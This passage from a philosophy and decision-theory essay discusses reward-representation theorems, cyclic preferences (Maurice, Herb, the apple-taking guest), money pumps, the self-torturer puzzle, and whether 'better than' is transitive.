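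Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add an axiom that they call memorylessness. Suppose that two possible futures start from the same state. The agent must rank them in the same way whatever history led to that state. Their theorem is that preferences satisfy this axiom and the other four exactly when each step t has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) such that

utility of t followed by a future = r(t) + m(t) × utility of that future,

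with the utility of an empty history set at 0.

The proof uses the fact that any two expected utility functions representing the same preferences over lotteries differ only in their zero point and unit. By memorylessness, the agent ranks lotteries over futures the same way whether or not step t comes first. So the utilities with t in front must equal the utilities without it multiplied by a positive number m(t), plus a constant r(t).

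Stronger axioms make the function simpler. The table applies each of them to the circling agent.

| Condition on preferences over histories | Utility of a history | The circling agent |
|---|---|---|
| The four axioms alone | Any number for each history | Some function fits, but it may require a memory of the whole past |
| Memorylessness | Each step's reward, plus a multiple of the utility of what follows | Reward of 1 for each move and a multiplier of 0.9 |
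| Additivity | The sum of the rewards | Reward of 1 for each move and no discount |
| Path-obliviousness, so that only the first and last states matter | A number for the last state minus a number for the first | A full round is worth 0, the same as staying put |

The last row is a version of the earlier point that gains which depend only on the wheel's position must cancel out over a full turn.

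Memorylessness resembles Decision-Tree Separability, but it applies to preferences rather than choices. The academic who takes the Fine-Grained Approach to resolute choice can accept separability and still violate memorylessness, because her ranking of the same two futures depends on her past. She cares whether she has paid for a contract that she could have kept. If she once had A, she prefers keeping C to paying for A, and if she never had it, she prefers paying for A. She could satisfy memorylessness again if the description of her present state included whether she had once held A.

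Bowling and colleagues consider histories of observations and actions, without assuming that the agent can observe the full state of the world. They replace memorylessness with an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. When the same step is added to the front of two histories, the difference in value between them must be multiplied by γ, a number between 0 and 1 that can depend on the step. With γ = 0.9, for example, one move round the cycle is worth 1 and no moves are worth 0. Adding another move to the front of each makes them worth 1.9 and 1, so the difference falls from 1 to 0.9.

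The axiom expresses this condition as indifference between two lotteries, so it refers only to preferences. When γ = 1, it means that the agent doesn't care which of two equally likely histories an extra step delays. Preferences satisfy this axiom and the other four exactly when they can be represented by a reward and a discount for each step, neither of which depends on earlier steps.

Without a discount, the rewards from circling forever add up to infinity. Bowling and colleagues therefore compare policies over their first n steps, and count one policy as at least as good as another if it does at least as well for every n from some point on. Circling is better than staying because it has earned n after n steps, while staying has earned 0. This is only one way to get from rewards to preferences over policies. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), which reviews these results, notes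 that the choices become much richer without the Markov property, the assumption that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next.

These reductions exclude some preferences that many people would consider reasonable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals that involve incomparable options or goods with no common measure. Weakening the axioms can recover some of these goals. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops continuity and proves that each reward then becomes a list of numbers. The agent compares totals by the first number and uses later ones only to break ties.

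That theorem still requires transitivity, as do the others. Bowling and colleagues defend the requirement in a single sentence, writing that "no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences". Because their theorem assumes transitivity, it is not an argument against the cycle of the man with the shirt tickets. If he keeps his cycle, no system of rewards can represent his preferences among Monday's shirts, no matter how much of the past the rewards depend on.

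## Rome, home or the mountains: when the options change with the alternatives

Whether the man with the shirt tickets may count one red shirt as two different outcomes depends on which differences between outcomes matter. Philosophers usually discuss this question through Maurice, a character John Broome invented.

Maurice can stay at home, visit Rome or go mountaineering. He prefers home to Rome because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could climb. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over climbing, because visiting Rome seems cultured.

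No utility function over home, Rome and the mountains can represent these preferences. But Maurice distinguishes two ways of staying at home. He ranks staying at home without being a coward first, then Rome, then the mountains, and staying at home as a coward last. This ranking has no cycle, so a utility function can represent it, for example by assigning the four options 4, 3, 2 and 1.

Filipović (2024) points out in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* that such cases are easy to construct. They need only two considerations, such as boredom and cowardice, that matter in some comparisons and not in others.

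The economist Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who takes an apple from the fruit basket if there are two, but takes nothing if there is only one, because it would be rude to take the last apple. No ranking of "an apple" and "nothing" explains both choices. They violate a condition that economists call alpha, which requires anyone who would choose an option from a larger set to still choose it when some of the other options are removed. The conflict disappears if she ranks taking an apple and leaving another first, taking nothing second, and taking the last apple third.

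Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that we cannot tell whether someone's choices are consistent without knowing something about her aims, her values or the norms she follows.

The guest with the apples contradicts herself over two options, but manners can also produce a cycle among three. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) describes a guest whose friend will eat whichever of two fruits the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple. Between the two apples, he politely takes the small one.

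### If any difference can separate outcomes

The trouble with this way of removing cycles is that it works for every agent. If we describe each option together with its alternative, three options make three pairs, and no outcome appears in more than one pair. The agent's choices therefore can't form a cycle, whatever they are, and we can represent them by giving a utility of 1 to the outcome it chooses in each pair and 0 to the one it rejects.

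Filipović's example is an investor called Herb, who prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He wants only a high return, but he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen and likes the idea of buying it when the alternative is Renault. If buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen and buying Fiat instead of Renault are different outcomes, his preferences don't form a cycle either.

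Broome used this problem against a view he named after David Hume. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes extreme Humeans, who hold that no preference is ever irrational, from moderate Humeans, who add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, including cycles. Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable. If moderate Humeans treat outcomes as distinct whenever they differ in any way, their ban on cycles rules out no choices. If they count only some differences, they have to say that certain preferences are irrational in themselves, such as preferring Fiat shares bought instead of Renault to the same shares bought instead of Volkswagen. Humeans deny that any single preference can be irrational in this way.

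Moderate Humeans can answer Herb as Filipović first describes him, because they also require people's preferences about means to fit their preferences about ends. Fiat shares earn the same return whatever else the broker had on offer, so someone who wants only a high return has no reason to distinguish between purchases of them by what the alternatives were. But suppose Herb hates owning Fiat shares that he chose over Volkswagen, regardless of what they earn. Then his preferences about means do fit his preferences about ends, and a critic has to claim that he is not permitted to care about this.

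### Broome's rule and Gustafsson's version

Under Broome's rule, two outcomes count as different exactly when they differ in a way that could make it rational to prefer one of them. If nothing could justify Herb in preferring one purchase of Fiat shares to the other, the two purchases count as the same outcome and his preferences are cyclic.

Broome also states another version of the rule, which lets outcomes be described in any detail but requires indifference between them when nothing could justify a preference. Herb then violates transitivity in a different place. He prefers a Fiat bought instead of a Renault to a Renault, a Renault to a Volkswagen, and a Volkswagen to a Fiat bought instead of a Volkswagen. By transitivity he must prefer the first Fiat purchase to the second, but the rule requires him to be indifferent between them.

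Gustafsson adopts a similar rule, the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference, which treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. The two rules could differ on outcomes that someone may reasonably find impossible to compare but may not reasonably prefer one to the other. Gustafsson's rule treats such outcomes as different, because rationality does not require indifference between them, while Broome's appears to treat them as the same.

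Gustafsson needs a rule like this because otherwise an agent could claim that the A it paid for differs from the A it could have kept. He thinks it is irrational to care about that difference, as we saw with the trader who remembers earlier offers.

His rule seems to have an absurd consequence for the coffee drinker who can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar. Perhaps rationality requires her to be indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three. The rule would then make one lump the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, so one would have to be the same as three, which it isn't. Gustafsson replies that she can tell one lump from two indirectly, by comparing each with a cup with three lumps. One lump tastes different from three but two lumps don't, so the first two cups differ and the rule need not treat them as the same.

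Mamou and Filipović disagree about how the rule applies to Maurice. Mamou takes it to imply that his two ways of staying at home are a single outcome. Filipović reads Broome as separating them if refusing the mountains really is cowardly, because cowardice makes the outcome worse. Filipović's reading fits Broome's wording better, since cowardice is the sort of thing that might justify a preference. But on this reading, applying the rule to Maurice requires first deciding whether his refusal would be cowardly and whether he may care about that.

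### Whether anyone can exploit Maurice

Suppose Maurice has a ticket for the mountains. A travel agent swaps it for a trip to Rome for a small fee, then lets him stay at home instead for a second fee. The agent now offers him the mountains again. Staying at home has become cowardly, so Maurice pays a third fee and goes climbing. He has paid three fees to end up with the trip he started with, even though a utility function represents his preferences.

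Broome compares this with stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him. Maurice was at home without being a coward, and the new offer took that away before he had made any decision. If he had known the offer was coming, he could have stayed with Rome, which he prefers to the mountains.

Even with foresight, Maurice would be vulnerable to a travel agent who came to his house and demanded a dollar for not mentioning the mountains. He may well pay, provided he doesn't think paying is cowardly too. But he would be paying to stay home without being a coward, which he could not have done by refusing every offer, because refusing the mountains would make him a coward. So Gustafsson's premise about exploitation does not show that he is irrational. He is paying a kind of protection money, as people with ordinary preferences also do.

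Filipović is not satisfied with the comparison to a stolen shirt. The travel agent hides nothing from Maurice and knows nothing that Maurice doesn't. Money pumps work by trading things like tickets, and Filipović argues that if transitive preferences over finely described outcomes don't protect people from losing money on their tickets, money pumps give them no reason to have such preferences. This is a good objection to recommending transitivity as protection against sharp traders. It is a weaker objection to Gustafsson, who doesn't claim that acyclic preferences are useful, but it shows that his argument depends on first deciding which outcomes are the same.

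Gustafsson raises a different difficulty about Maurice. Suppose Maurice also prefers the mountains to home-when-the-only-alternative-is-Rome. Since he prefers home-when-the-only-alternative-is-Rome to Rome, and Rome to the mountains, his preferences are cyclic again. But nobody can run a money pump on them, because that would require offering him a choice between the mountains and home-when-the-only-alternative-is-Rome, and once the mountains are on offer, Rome is not the only alternative. Gustafsson calls preferences non-practical when they include a comparison that corresponds to no possible choice.

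His solution uses his rule about indifference. Maurice may reasonably care whether he is a coward, but not about what the alternative happened to be. So rationality requires him to be indifferent between staying home when the only alternative is Rome and staying home without being a coward, and under the rule these are the same outcome. Maurice can face a choice between the mountains and staying home without being a coward. For instance, he might have climbed something far more dangerous the week before, so that nobody could reasonably call him a coward for resting. The money pump can then use options of this kind.

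This works for Maurice because we can separate cowardice from the list of alternatives. It would not work for someone who cared about the list itself, and Gustafsson excludes that person by calling the concern irrational. His argument against cycles therefore includes a claim about what people may rationally care about, as well as premises about planning and paying.

### Attempts to keep rationality formal

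In *Rational preference* (1996), James Dreier writes that Humeanism has very strong attractions, and he tries to defend its moderate form against Broome. His proposal, as Filipović describes it, lets Maurice divide outcomes as he likes but requires his non-practical preferences to be transitive too. Maurice prefers home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to the mountains, so he must also prefer home without cowardice to the mountains. He can never face that choice, but he can imagine it. If he finds that he would still rather go to the mountains, his preferences are irrational. They are also irrational if he had failed to notice the cycle, or had noticed it and did not care about the relation between the options. The proposal does not require Dreier to decide whether anyone ought to mind being a coward.

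Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who has the same three preferences for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves Rome. But she prefers home to Rome because in Rome she would be homesick if she knew she could have stayed at home. Mauricette would prefer the mountains to home whatever the alternative, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, though her reasons seem no worse than his. Dreier could reply that in her case we should divide Rome instead of home, so that she ranks Rome without homesickness first, then the mountains, home, and Rome with homesickness. Mamou considers an amendment along these lines and complains that people would have to check a great many imaginary comparisons before they could claim to be rational.

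Herb is a bigger problem for Dreier's requirement. Filipović points out that Herb, like anyone else with cyclic choices, can meet it by adding suitable imaginary preferences to the ones he has. The requirement rules out some combinations of attitudes but no pattern of choices, so an adviser who sees only what Herb buys could never use it to criticise him. Whether that makes the requirement empty depends on what one wants from a theory of rationality.

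Philip Pettit, another philosopher, thinks that decision theory is incomplete on its own. As Mamou reports his view, people want outcomes for their properties. John may want to see a film tonight and also not want to, because going would disappoint his mother. To decide which outcomes are the same, we have to know which properties motivate people, and Pettit thinks we have to get this from our everyday understanding of psychology. His addition to decision theory is therefore an account of what people do care about, not of what they are permitted to care about.

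Mamou also wants a separate theory, though not one based on everyday psychology. He argues that decision theory always assumes a description that includes everything relevant to the agent. Maurice is irrational if "home, Rome, mountains" is such a description, but not if the description has to mention cowardice. Decision theory can't determine which description is right, and Mamou thinks Broome was wrong to expect it to. This defends decision theory against the charge of being empty, but it leaves the hard part, choosing the description, to the separate theory. As Filipović says, if that theory accepts whatever Herb finds relevant, it won't count him as irrational, and if it doesn't, it will have to specify what he ought to find relevant.

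The paper *Rational choice* offers a different formal requirement. By this standard, someone is rational if and only if, whenever her way of choosing permits her to reach an outcome through a series of decisions, it also permits her to choose that outcome directly from all the outcomes the series could have had. This restricts some choices but does not imply alpha, so Sen's guest can refuse the last apple without anyone having to redescribe it. But to apply the requirement, we have to decide when an outcome of a series is the same as an outcome of a direct choice, and Maurice's case shows that this can be difficult.

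Filipović would rather keep the coarse descriptions and give up the idea that rationality always requires transitivity. Maurice's options are then home, Rome and the mountains, and his reasons for preferring one to another may change with the pair. If all three are acceptable to him, he can take the first he is offered and stop. This keeps him from switching endlessly between them, but only because he stops consulting his preferences. If the mountains come first, he goes climbing, even though he would rather have gone to Rome.

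### Pairs of options and whole worlds

Jordan Howard Sobel accepts some cycles while still holding that an agent's values have a consistent order. In *Cyclical Preferences and World Bayesianism* (1997), he distinguishes pairwise preferences, which are certain hypothetical choices, from preferences proper, which compare the values that an agent actually places on things. He argues that pairwise preferences can go in a circle even when they are rational, but that preferences proper cannot.

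Maurice's choices illustrate the distinction if we treat each as a choice between two worlds, where a world includes everything that happens and everything he could have done instead.

| Maurice's choice | World he chooses | World he rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | At home, not a coward: 4 | In Rome: 3 |
| Rome or the mountains | In Rome: 3 | In the mountains: 2 |
| The mountains or home | In the mountains: 2 | At home, a coward: 1 |

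His choices form a cycle when we list them by destination, but he always chooses the world with the higher value. A commenter on *a confusion about preference orderings* says that decision theorists in philosophy commonly take preferences to be about possible worlds, including their past and future.

Before he knows what the alternative will be, Maurice can give plain "home" a value too. Mamou shows how, using Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which the value of an option is the average value of the ways it might turn out, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the numbers in the table also measure how strongly Maurice feels, and he thinks staying at home is as likely as not to be cowardly. Home is then worth (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, which puts it between Rome and the mountains. When he learns what the alternative is, the value of home goes up to 4 or down to 1. Mamou adds that we can't tell from this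 calculation whether Maurice is rational to care about cowardice.

Sobel's claim that preferences proper can't cycle is convincing if an agent values each world separately and then compares the values, because the values already have an order. But the man with the shirt tickets might say he has no opinion about a red Monday except in comparison with a yellow or a green one. On Sobel's account he would then have pairwise preferences but no preferences proper among the three.

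In *Money Pumps*, Sobel (2001) holds that cyclic preferences can be reasonable even if they leave an agent open to exploitation. He returns to George, a character whose cyclic preferences he had defended as reasonable. George escapes one money pump by backward induction, but a pump designed by Rabinowicz ruins him. The earlier proof that backward induction protects an agent with a utility function doesn't rule out George's ruin, because it depends on each option keeping the same number throughout the series, and a utility function over worlds need not give George's holdings fixed numbers.

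### Cowardice, politeness and the bare wish to have moved

If Maurice is right that refusing the mountains would be cowardly, cowardice easily passes Broome's test, because people can reasonably care about their own courage. Someone who backs out of a climb from fear has failed at something, unlike someone who skips Rome out of boredom.

Filipović makes the case harder by changing Maurice's reason. Maurice now expects to spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing that after turning down the real ones. Filipović doubts that Broome can say whether feeling silly justifies treating the outcomes as different. If it does, it's unclear why Herb's hatred of some purchases wouldn't justify it too. If it doesn't, Broome seems to need a list of the feelings that rationality allows.

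Part of the answer may be that feelings are part of the outcome. An evening spent feeling silly is less pleasant than one without that feeling, and it isn't irrational to want a pleasant evening. Likewise, if owning certain shares will really make Herb miserable, it makes sense for him to avoid them, even though we might think his misery foolish. He has no such excuse if he merely thinks worse of Fiat while looking at Volkswagen and will feel the same about his shares afterwards either way. Filipović reports that Broome rejects a similar case, in which a comparison brings new considerations to mind without changing how good the outcome is.

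Politeness cases are easier in one respect, because their outcomes visibly differ. A guest who takes one of two apples leaves one for someone else, while a guest who takes the last apple leaves none. Similarly, Mamou's guest chooses both his own food and his friend's, so "a big apple for me and an orange for my friend" is a different outcome from "a big apple for me and a small one for my friend". We would have good reason to distinguish these outcomes even if we knew nothing about table manners.

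If nobody else wants the last apple, the guest's only reason to leave it is that taking it would be rude, and what counts as rude depends on where she is. Filipović argues that any rule for separating outcomes will depend on such local facts, so two people with the same preferences and reasoning could differ in whether they are rational because they live in different places. This is less strange than it sounds if the guest cares about not offending her hosts, because she then has the same aim everywhere and local customs determine how she can achieve it.

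The bare wish to have gone from A to B is the hardest of these reasons to judge. Suppose an agent circles through A, B and C and says that it wants to have made each move. We saw earlier that a utility function can reward it for moving. But this agent doesn't enjoy the journey, want variety or aim to achieve anything. B is exactly the same whether the agent arrives from A or has been there all along, and the agent just wants to have come from A.

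Gustafsson's treatment of Maurice suggests that this wish should not count. If Maurice may care about cowardice but not about the alternative as such, then presumably the agent may care about what a journey brings but not about the journey as such. Rationality would then require it to be indifferent between the two ways of being in B, and if it prefers each state to the one before, its preferences would be cyclic again. But the rule doesn't show that the wish is irrational, because we have to decide that before we can apply the rule. A Humean can point out that people want to walk down every street in their town or reach a summit by the north face, and that it's hard to explain why these wishes are acceptable but the agent's is not.

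Dreier's approach at least lets us test whether the agent has the wish. We could offer to put it straight into B, or to put it in A first and let it move to B for an extra cent. An agent that wants to have gone from A to B will pay the cent. An agent that merely prefers B to A will go straight to B, so it can't cite the wish to justify a cycle in its preferences among the three states. If the agent pays, a critic who still calls it irrational has to argue that the wish is not worth having.

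## The self-torturer: a thousand small improvements that end in something worse

Someone who wants only more money and less pain can also have cyclic preferences. His desires are harder to fault than the bare wish to have gone from A to B, which a critic can call pointless.

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagines a man wearing a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. At the start of each week he may compare settings, after which the dial returns to where it was. He can then stay there or accept $10,000 to move up one setting, but he can never move back down. If he always moves up, after about 19 years he will have $10 million and so much pain that he would gladly give the money back to turn the device off. The pain need not be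 extreme at any moment for him to want this, because it will last for the rest of his life.

If each number stands for stopping at that setting with the money earned so far, the self-torturer prefers

1 to 0, 2 to 1, 3 to 2, and so on up to 1,000 to 999, but 0 to 1,000.

A utility function would have to rise a thousand times in a row and finish below its starting value.

Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker with a three-option version of this cycle. Taking out a lump of sugar corresponds to turning the dial up one setting, and she would rather have three lumps than one. Two lumps looks like a sensible place to stop, since that cup tastes the same as the one with three and is healthier, but she has the same reason to go from two lumps to one.

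Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, divide the challenge to standard decision theory into three claims. The first is that the self-torturer would take the money for any one step offered on its own. The second is that at some high setting he would pay back all his earnings and more to return to 0. The third is that neither preference is irrational. A defender of the standard theory must reject the third claim, and can't do so just by noting that the preferences form a cycle, because the dispute is about whether cycles are irrational. The defender has to show what is irrational about taking $10,000 for a change one can't feel, or about refusing a lifetime of agony no matter how much money is offered.

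Most people seem to share both attitudes, which is why philosophers use the case to defend cyclic preferences. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn compares the self-torturer to people who like to eat but also care about their appearance. In *The Problem of Self-Torture*, White (2015) describes passing a doughnut shop on the way to the train. One more doughnut never makes a noticeable difference to his health, however many he has already eaten, but a doughnut every day would.

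### Choosing where to stop

Foresight alone can keep the self-torturer out of agony. Suppose he prefers the higher of two settings when they are at most 100 apart, and the lower when they are further apart. From 900 or above he would go on to 1,000. At 899 he would stop, because going on would take him to 1,000, which is 101 settings higher. From any of the 100 settings below 899 he would go on to 899, but at 798 he would stop, and the same pattern repeats down the dial. The lowest stopping point is 91, so he turns the dial 91 times and stops with $910,000.

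However, this answer depends on the dial's highest setting, which he never gets near. If the dial went up to 1,009, by the same reasoning he would stop at 100 with $1 million. If it went up to 1,010, the lowest stopping point would be 0, so he would refuse the first $10,000.

Quinn's simpler solution is that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though he will prefer to go one step further when he gets there. This is a form of resolute choice. Quinn holds that a reasonable plan still binds an agent who correctly foresaw everything relevant, including his later preferences.

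Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, points out that the usual theory of instrumental rationality doesn't support this advice. Under that theory, an agent may not give up something he prefers and can still get. At every setting below 1,000, the self-torturer would rather stop one setting higher, and he can. The theory therefore forbids him to stop at any of these settings, including the one he planned.

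White objects instead that the self-torturer can go badly wrong without breaking a plan. Suppose he makes no plan, trusts himself to stop in time, and ends up at 1,000. His serious mistake can't be the lack of a plan either, because he could have avoided it by stopping at a comfortable setting, still without a plan.

Requiring the self-torturer to keep to a plan also seems too strict. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine someone who plans to stop at setting 25 but stops at 26 instead. She has more money and feels no worse. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that the self-torturer should keep to his plan because, if he abandons it, he can expect to continue to 1,000 and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person has good reason to expect to stop before the outcome is plainly unacceptable.

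White proposes judging the self-torturer by the plans that would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not he adopted one. This explains what is wrong with reaching setting 1,000 without a plan, and it can allow stopping at 26 as well as at 25. But if there is no sharp line between reasonable and unreasonable plans, the same puzzle arises near the highest reasonable stopping point, where one more step again seems harmless.

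### The price of an average step

A critic can argue that some steps must not be worth taking, even if nobody can feel which ones. Suppose the self-torturer's pain rises by 100 units over the 1,000 steps, an average of 0.1 units per step, and he would need $12 million to put up with all 100 units, or $120,000 a unit. The average step then adds $12,000 worth of pain and pays $10,000. Some step must add at least the average amount of pain, so that step is not worth taking.

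The steps need not be equal, and the price of pain need not be constant. If v(n) is the overall value of stopping at setting n, then

[v(1) − v(0)] + [v(2) − v(1)] + … + [v(1,000) − v(999)] = v(1,000) − v(0).

The right side is negative because he prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, so at least one of the differences on the left must be negative. This gives him a reason for caution even if he doesn't know which one it is. If he thinks each step is equally likely to add any given share of the pain, every step has an expected cost of $12,000.

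A more realistic assumption is that the early steps add less pain than the later ones. In the next table, the price is still $120,000 per unit of pain, but the pain at setting n is 100 × (n/1,000)² units.

| Setting | Money | Pain in units | Cost of the pain | Money minus cost | Cost of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $12 |
| 200 | $2,000,000 | 4 | $480,000 | $1,520,000 | $4,812 |
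| 417 | $4,170,000 | 17.4 | $2,086,668 | $2,083,332 | $10,020 |
| 700 | $7,000,000 | 49 | $5,880,000 | $1,120,000 | $16,812 |
| 1,000 | $10,000,000 | 100 | $12,000,000 | −$2,000,000 | None |

On these figures, he should stop at 417. The next step would pay him $10,000 but add about 0.08 units of pain, which is as bad for him as losing $10,020. A net loss of $20 is easy to miss, which may be why the step seems reasonable. Even the last step, from 999 to 1,000, leaves him only about $14,000 worse off, but the steps after 417 together leave him more than $4 million worse off.

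A defender of the cycle can reject two parts of the calculation. One is the claim that the average step adds 0.1 units of pain. If pain is only how one feels, and two settings feel the same, then moving between them adds no pain. But on this view, each setting is as painful as the next, and yet a thousand steps end in agony, so "equally painful" can't be transitive.

The other is the claim that the harm of the whole series is the sum of the harms of its steps. The defender can grant that every step hurts a little and still hold that a large increase in pain is worse than all the small increases that make it up. Money may compensate for each small increase even if no amount compensates for the large one. On this view, no single function v gives the value of every setting. Cyclic preferences never have such a function, so the defender can object that the critic assumed one at the start.

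### Detecting what he cannot feel

In *Self torture and group beneficence*, Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997) try to show that the small differences are real and matter to the self-torturer. During a trial period, he experiences the settings in different orders and gives each a description, such as "not painful", "slightly painful" or "moderately painful". Afterwards he learns how often he used each description at each setting. Since he describes 0 and 1,000 very differently, the frequencies must differ between some neighbouring settings. For example, he might call one setting "slightly painful" in 96.3% of trials and the next in 96%, and call them "moderately painful" in the rest.

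He would need tens of thousands of trials to tell a gap that small from chance. But Arntzenius and McCarthy think that once he knows about the gap, he should expect more pain at the higher setting. Since he cares about pain, at some point the money should no longer make up for the increase.

Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now, not about how he would describe the same setting at other times. They also argue that the puzzle doesn't need imperceptible steps. If each step paid $100,000, accepting a slight but noticeable increase in pain would seem just as reasonable.

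Arntzenius and McCarthy expect each extra payment to matter less as the self-torturer gets richer, until even a slight increase in pain outweighs the next payment. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that nothing guarantees he will reach that point before he would rather be back at 0, and that larger payments could delay it. But if each setting has a value, he is guaranteed to reach it first, because the value can't fall below its starting level without first going down at some step. In the table, the first step that makes him worse off comes at 417, and he doesn't prefer 0 to his current setting until 834. So their answer works only if the settings don't each have a value, which was the point in dispute.

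Their example of smoking avoids hidden differences. Suppose each cigarette gives the same pleasure and has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. They argue that under standard theory, a person with stable preferences can then only smoke always or never, while smoking a few cigarettes and quitting seems perfectly rational. The theory can permit quitting after a few if the first cigarettes are more enjoyable than later ones or satisfy a curiosity, but the example excludes such differences.

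Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, argues without assuming that pains can be added that some step must be worse. In Elga's case, up to a thousand people each raise the level of a machine that causes a victim discomfort, and the victim can't distinguish neighbouring levels. Suppose that no level is worse for the victim than the one below it. One lottery picks a level from 0 to 999 at random, and a second sets the machine one level higher than that pick. Whatever the pick, the second lottery's result is not worse than the first's, so it seems permissible to choose the second lottery, and that lottery can't be worse for the victim.

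But both lotteries give the same chance of every level from 1 to 999. The only difference is that the second has a one-in-a-thousand chance of level 1,000 where the first has the same chance of level 0, so the second is worse. To avoid the contradiction, we must accept that some level is worse than the one below it. Elga doesn't identify that level, and adds that on some theories of vagueness no statement of the form "this level is the worse one" is true.

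The self-torturer could accept this conclusion and still think that the painful step was worth $10,000. But the argument also works if each prize includes the money that goes with its setting. Whatever the pick, he prefers the higher setting. Yet judging by the overall chances, he prefers the lottery that might leave him at 0 to the one that might leave him at 1,000. The academic faced the same conflict when she held a lottery ticket for one of three contracts. To keep his cyclic preferences, he must give up one of these two ways of comparing lotteries.

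### Goals that no single step defeats

Tenenbaum and Raffman leave the self-torturer's preferences as they are and change the account of what rationality requires. They start with someone writing a book. She has to spend many afternoons on it, but she could miss any one of them and still finish. How good the book has to be and how long she may take are also vague. They call an aim like this a vague project.

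Someone who passes seven shops on the way home and needs milk can skip any one of them, but if she has skipped the first six, she must stop at the seventh. A writer, by contrast, never reaches an afternoon when she must work because she skipped the earlier ones. Rationality requires her to work often enough and permits her to work on particular afternoons, even when she would rather read the newspaper.

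The self-torturer has two vague projects, a life relatively free of pain and a decent amount of money. The first permits him to stop turning the dial, and the second requires him not to stop too early. He is rational if he achieves both to an acceptable degree. If he turns the dial all the way to 1,000, his series of choices is irrational as a whole, although no single choice is irrational. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this top-down irrationality.

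Their account treats a single offer differently from a series of offers. In their example, Barry has mild back pain, and someone offers him $100,000 to take one injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. Because there will be no further injections, he can accept and still have a relatively painless life, so he should take the money. An additive theory implies that he should refuse if his pain has already passed a certain point, which many people find hard to believe.

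Gustafsson rejects top-down irrationality, holding that if an agent's beliefs and preferences are rational, an irrational series of choices must include at least one irrational choice. Nobody can choose a whole series in an instant, so a rule that prohibited the series but none of its steps could not guide anyone away from completing it. Tenenbaum and Raffman can answer that the self-torturer is permitted to stop at many points and needs to stop only once. But if he keeps putting it off, he never reaches a point at which, on their view, he must stop.

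A blogger argues in *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) that avoiding pain is a matter of degree, not a vague project. On this view, less pain is always better, and a writer normally wants her book to be as good as possible, not just to meet some vague standard. If that is right, the self-torturer should look for the best combination of money and pain. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, objects that Tenenbaum and Raffman's argument can't succeed if vague projects only give rise to the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand seems to leave a heap, but repeating this eventually leaves a single grain. Few people conclude that arithmetic needs revising, and Elson sees no better reason here to revise the theory of choice. In *Rational powers in action III*, Tenenbaum still denies that there must be a last moment at which someone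 baking a cake can stop listening to the radio without spoiling the cake.

Andreou thinks that people not only prefer some options to others but also sort them into categories, such as terrible, poor, good and great. Some settings leave the self-torturer rich and comfortable, while 1,000 is terrible. In Andreou's view, instrumental rationality requires him not to end up in an unnecessarily low category, even if that means turning down an option he prefers. Andreou finds the usual statement of the puzzle misleading because it suggests that the trouble is ending up with something he likes less than what he started with. That can't be what makes 1,000 a bad place to end, since his preferences form a cycle and he will like another setting better wherever he stops.

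This explains why the self-torturer's cycle is more dangerous than that of the coffee drinker, none of whose three cups is terrible. But it also means the academic's fee matters less than one might expect. A full professorship with a $20 fee is presumably in the same category as one without, so the categories alone give her no reason to avoid paying it.

### When "better than" goes in a circle

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have argued that "better than" can be cyclic, just as preferences can. Suppose a person suffers agony of intensity 100 for one year. Pain of intensity 99 for three years seems worse, and pain of intensity 98 for nine years seems worse again. If we continue this way, we reach a faint ache of intensity 1 that lasts 3⁹⁹ years. If "worse than" is transitive, the ache is worse than the year of agony. Rachels and Temkin find it more plausible that the agony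 is worse, and conclude that "better than" is not transitive.

Anyone would notice that a pain lasted three times as long, so the tests proposed by Arntzenius and McCarthy don't help here. Additivity also has a different result. If a pain's badness is its intensity times its duration, the badness rises at every step, and we have to accept that the ache is worse than the agony. Someone who thinks that no amount of faint aching could be as bad as a year of agony can also assign numbers to pains, by setting an upper limit on how bad the ache can be. But then at some step, tripling the duration does not make up for a slight fall in intensity.

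Temkin explains this by arguing that different considerations matter in different comparisons. Duration matters most when two pains are about equally intense, but intensity matters most when one is agony and the other is barely noticeable. Similarly, Maurice's reasons when he compares home with Rome differ from his reasons when he compares home with the mountains.

John Broome replies that "better than" is transitive because of what it means. "Better" is the comparative of "good", as "taller" is of "tall", and a comparative means that one thing has more of some property than another. If A has more goodness than B, and B has more than C, then A has more than C. So one of the judgments about pain must be false, and Broome suspects that our intuitions about enormous durations are wrong. Temkin and Rachels could stop using "better" and ask instead which outcome in each pair there is more reason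 to choose. That relation could be cyclic and still be clear, like "would beat in a match" among tennis players.

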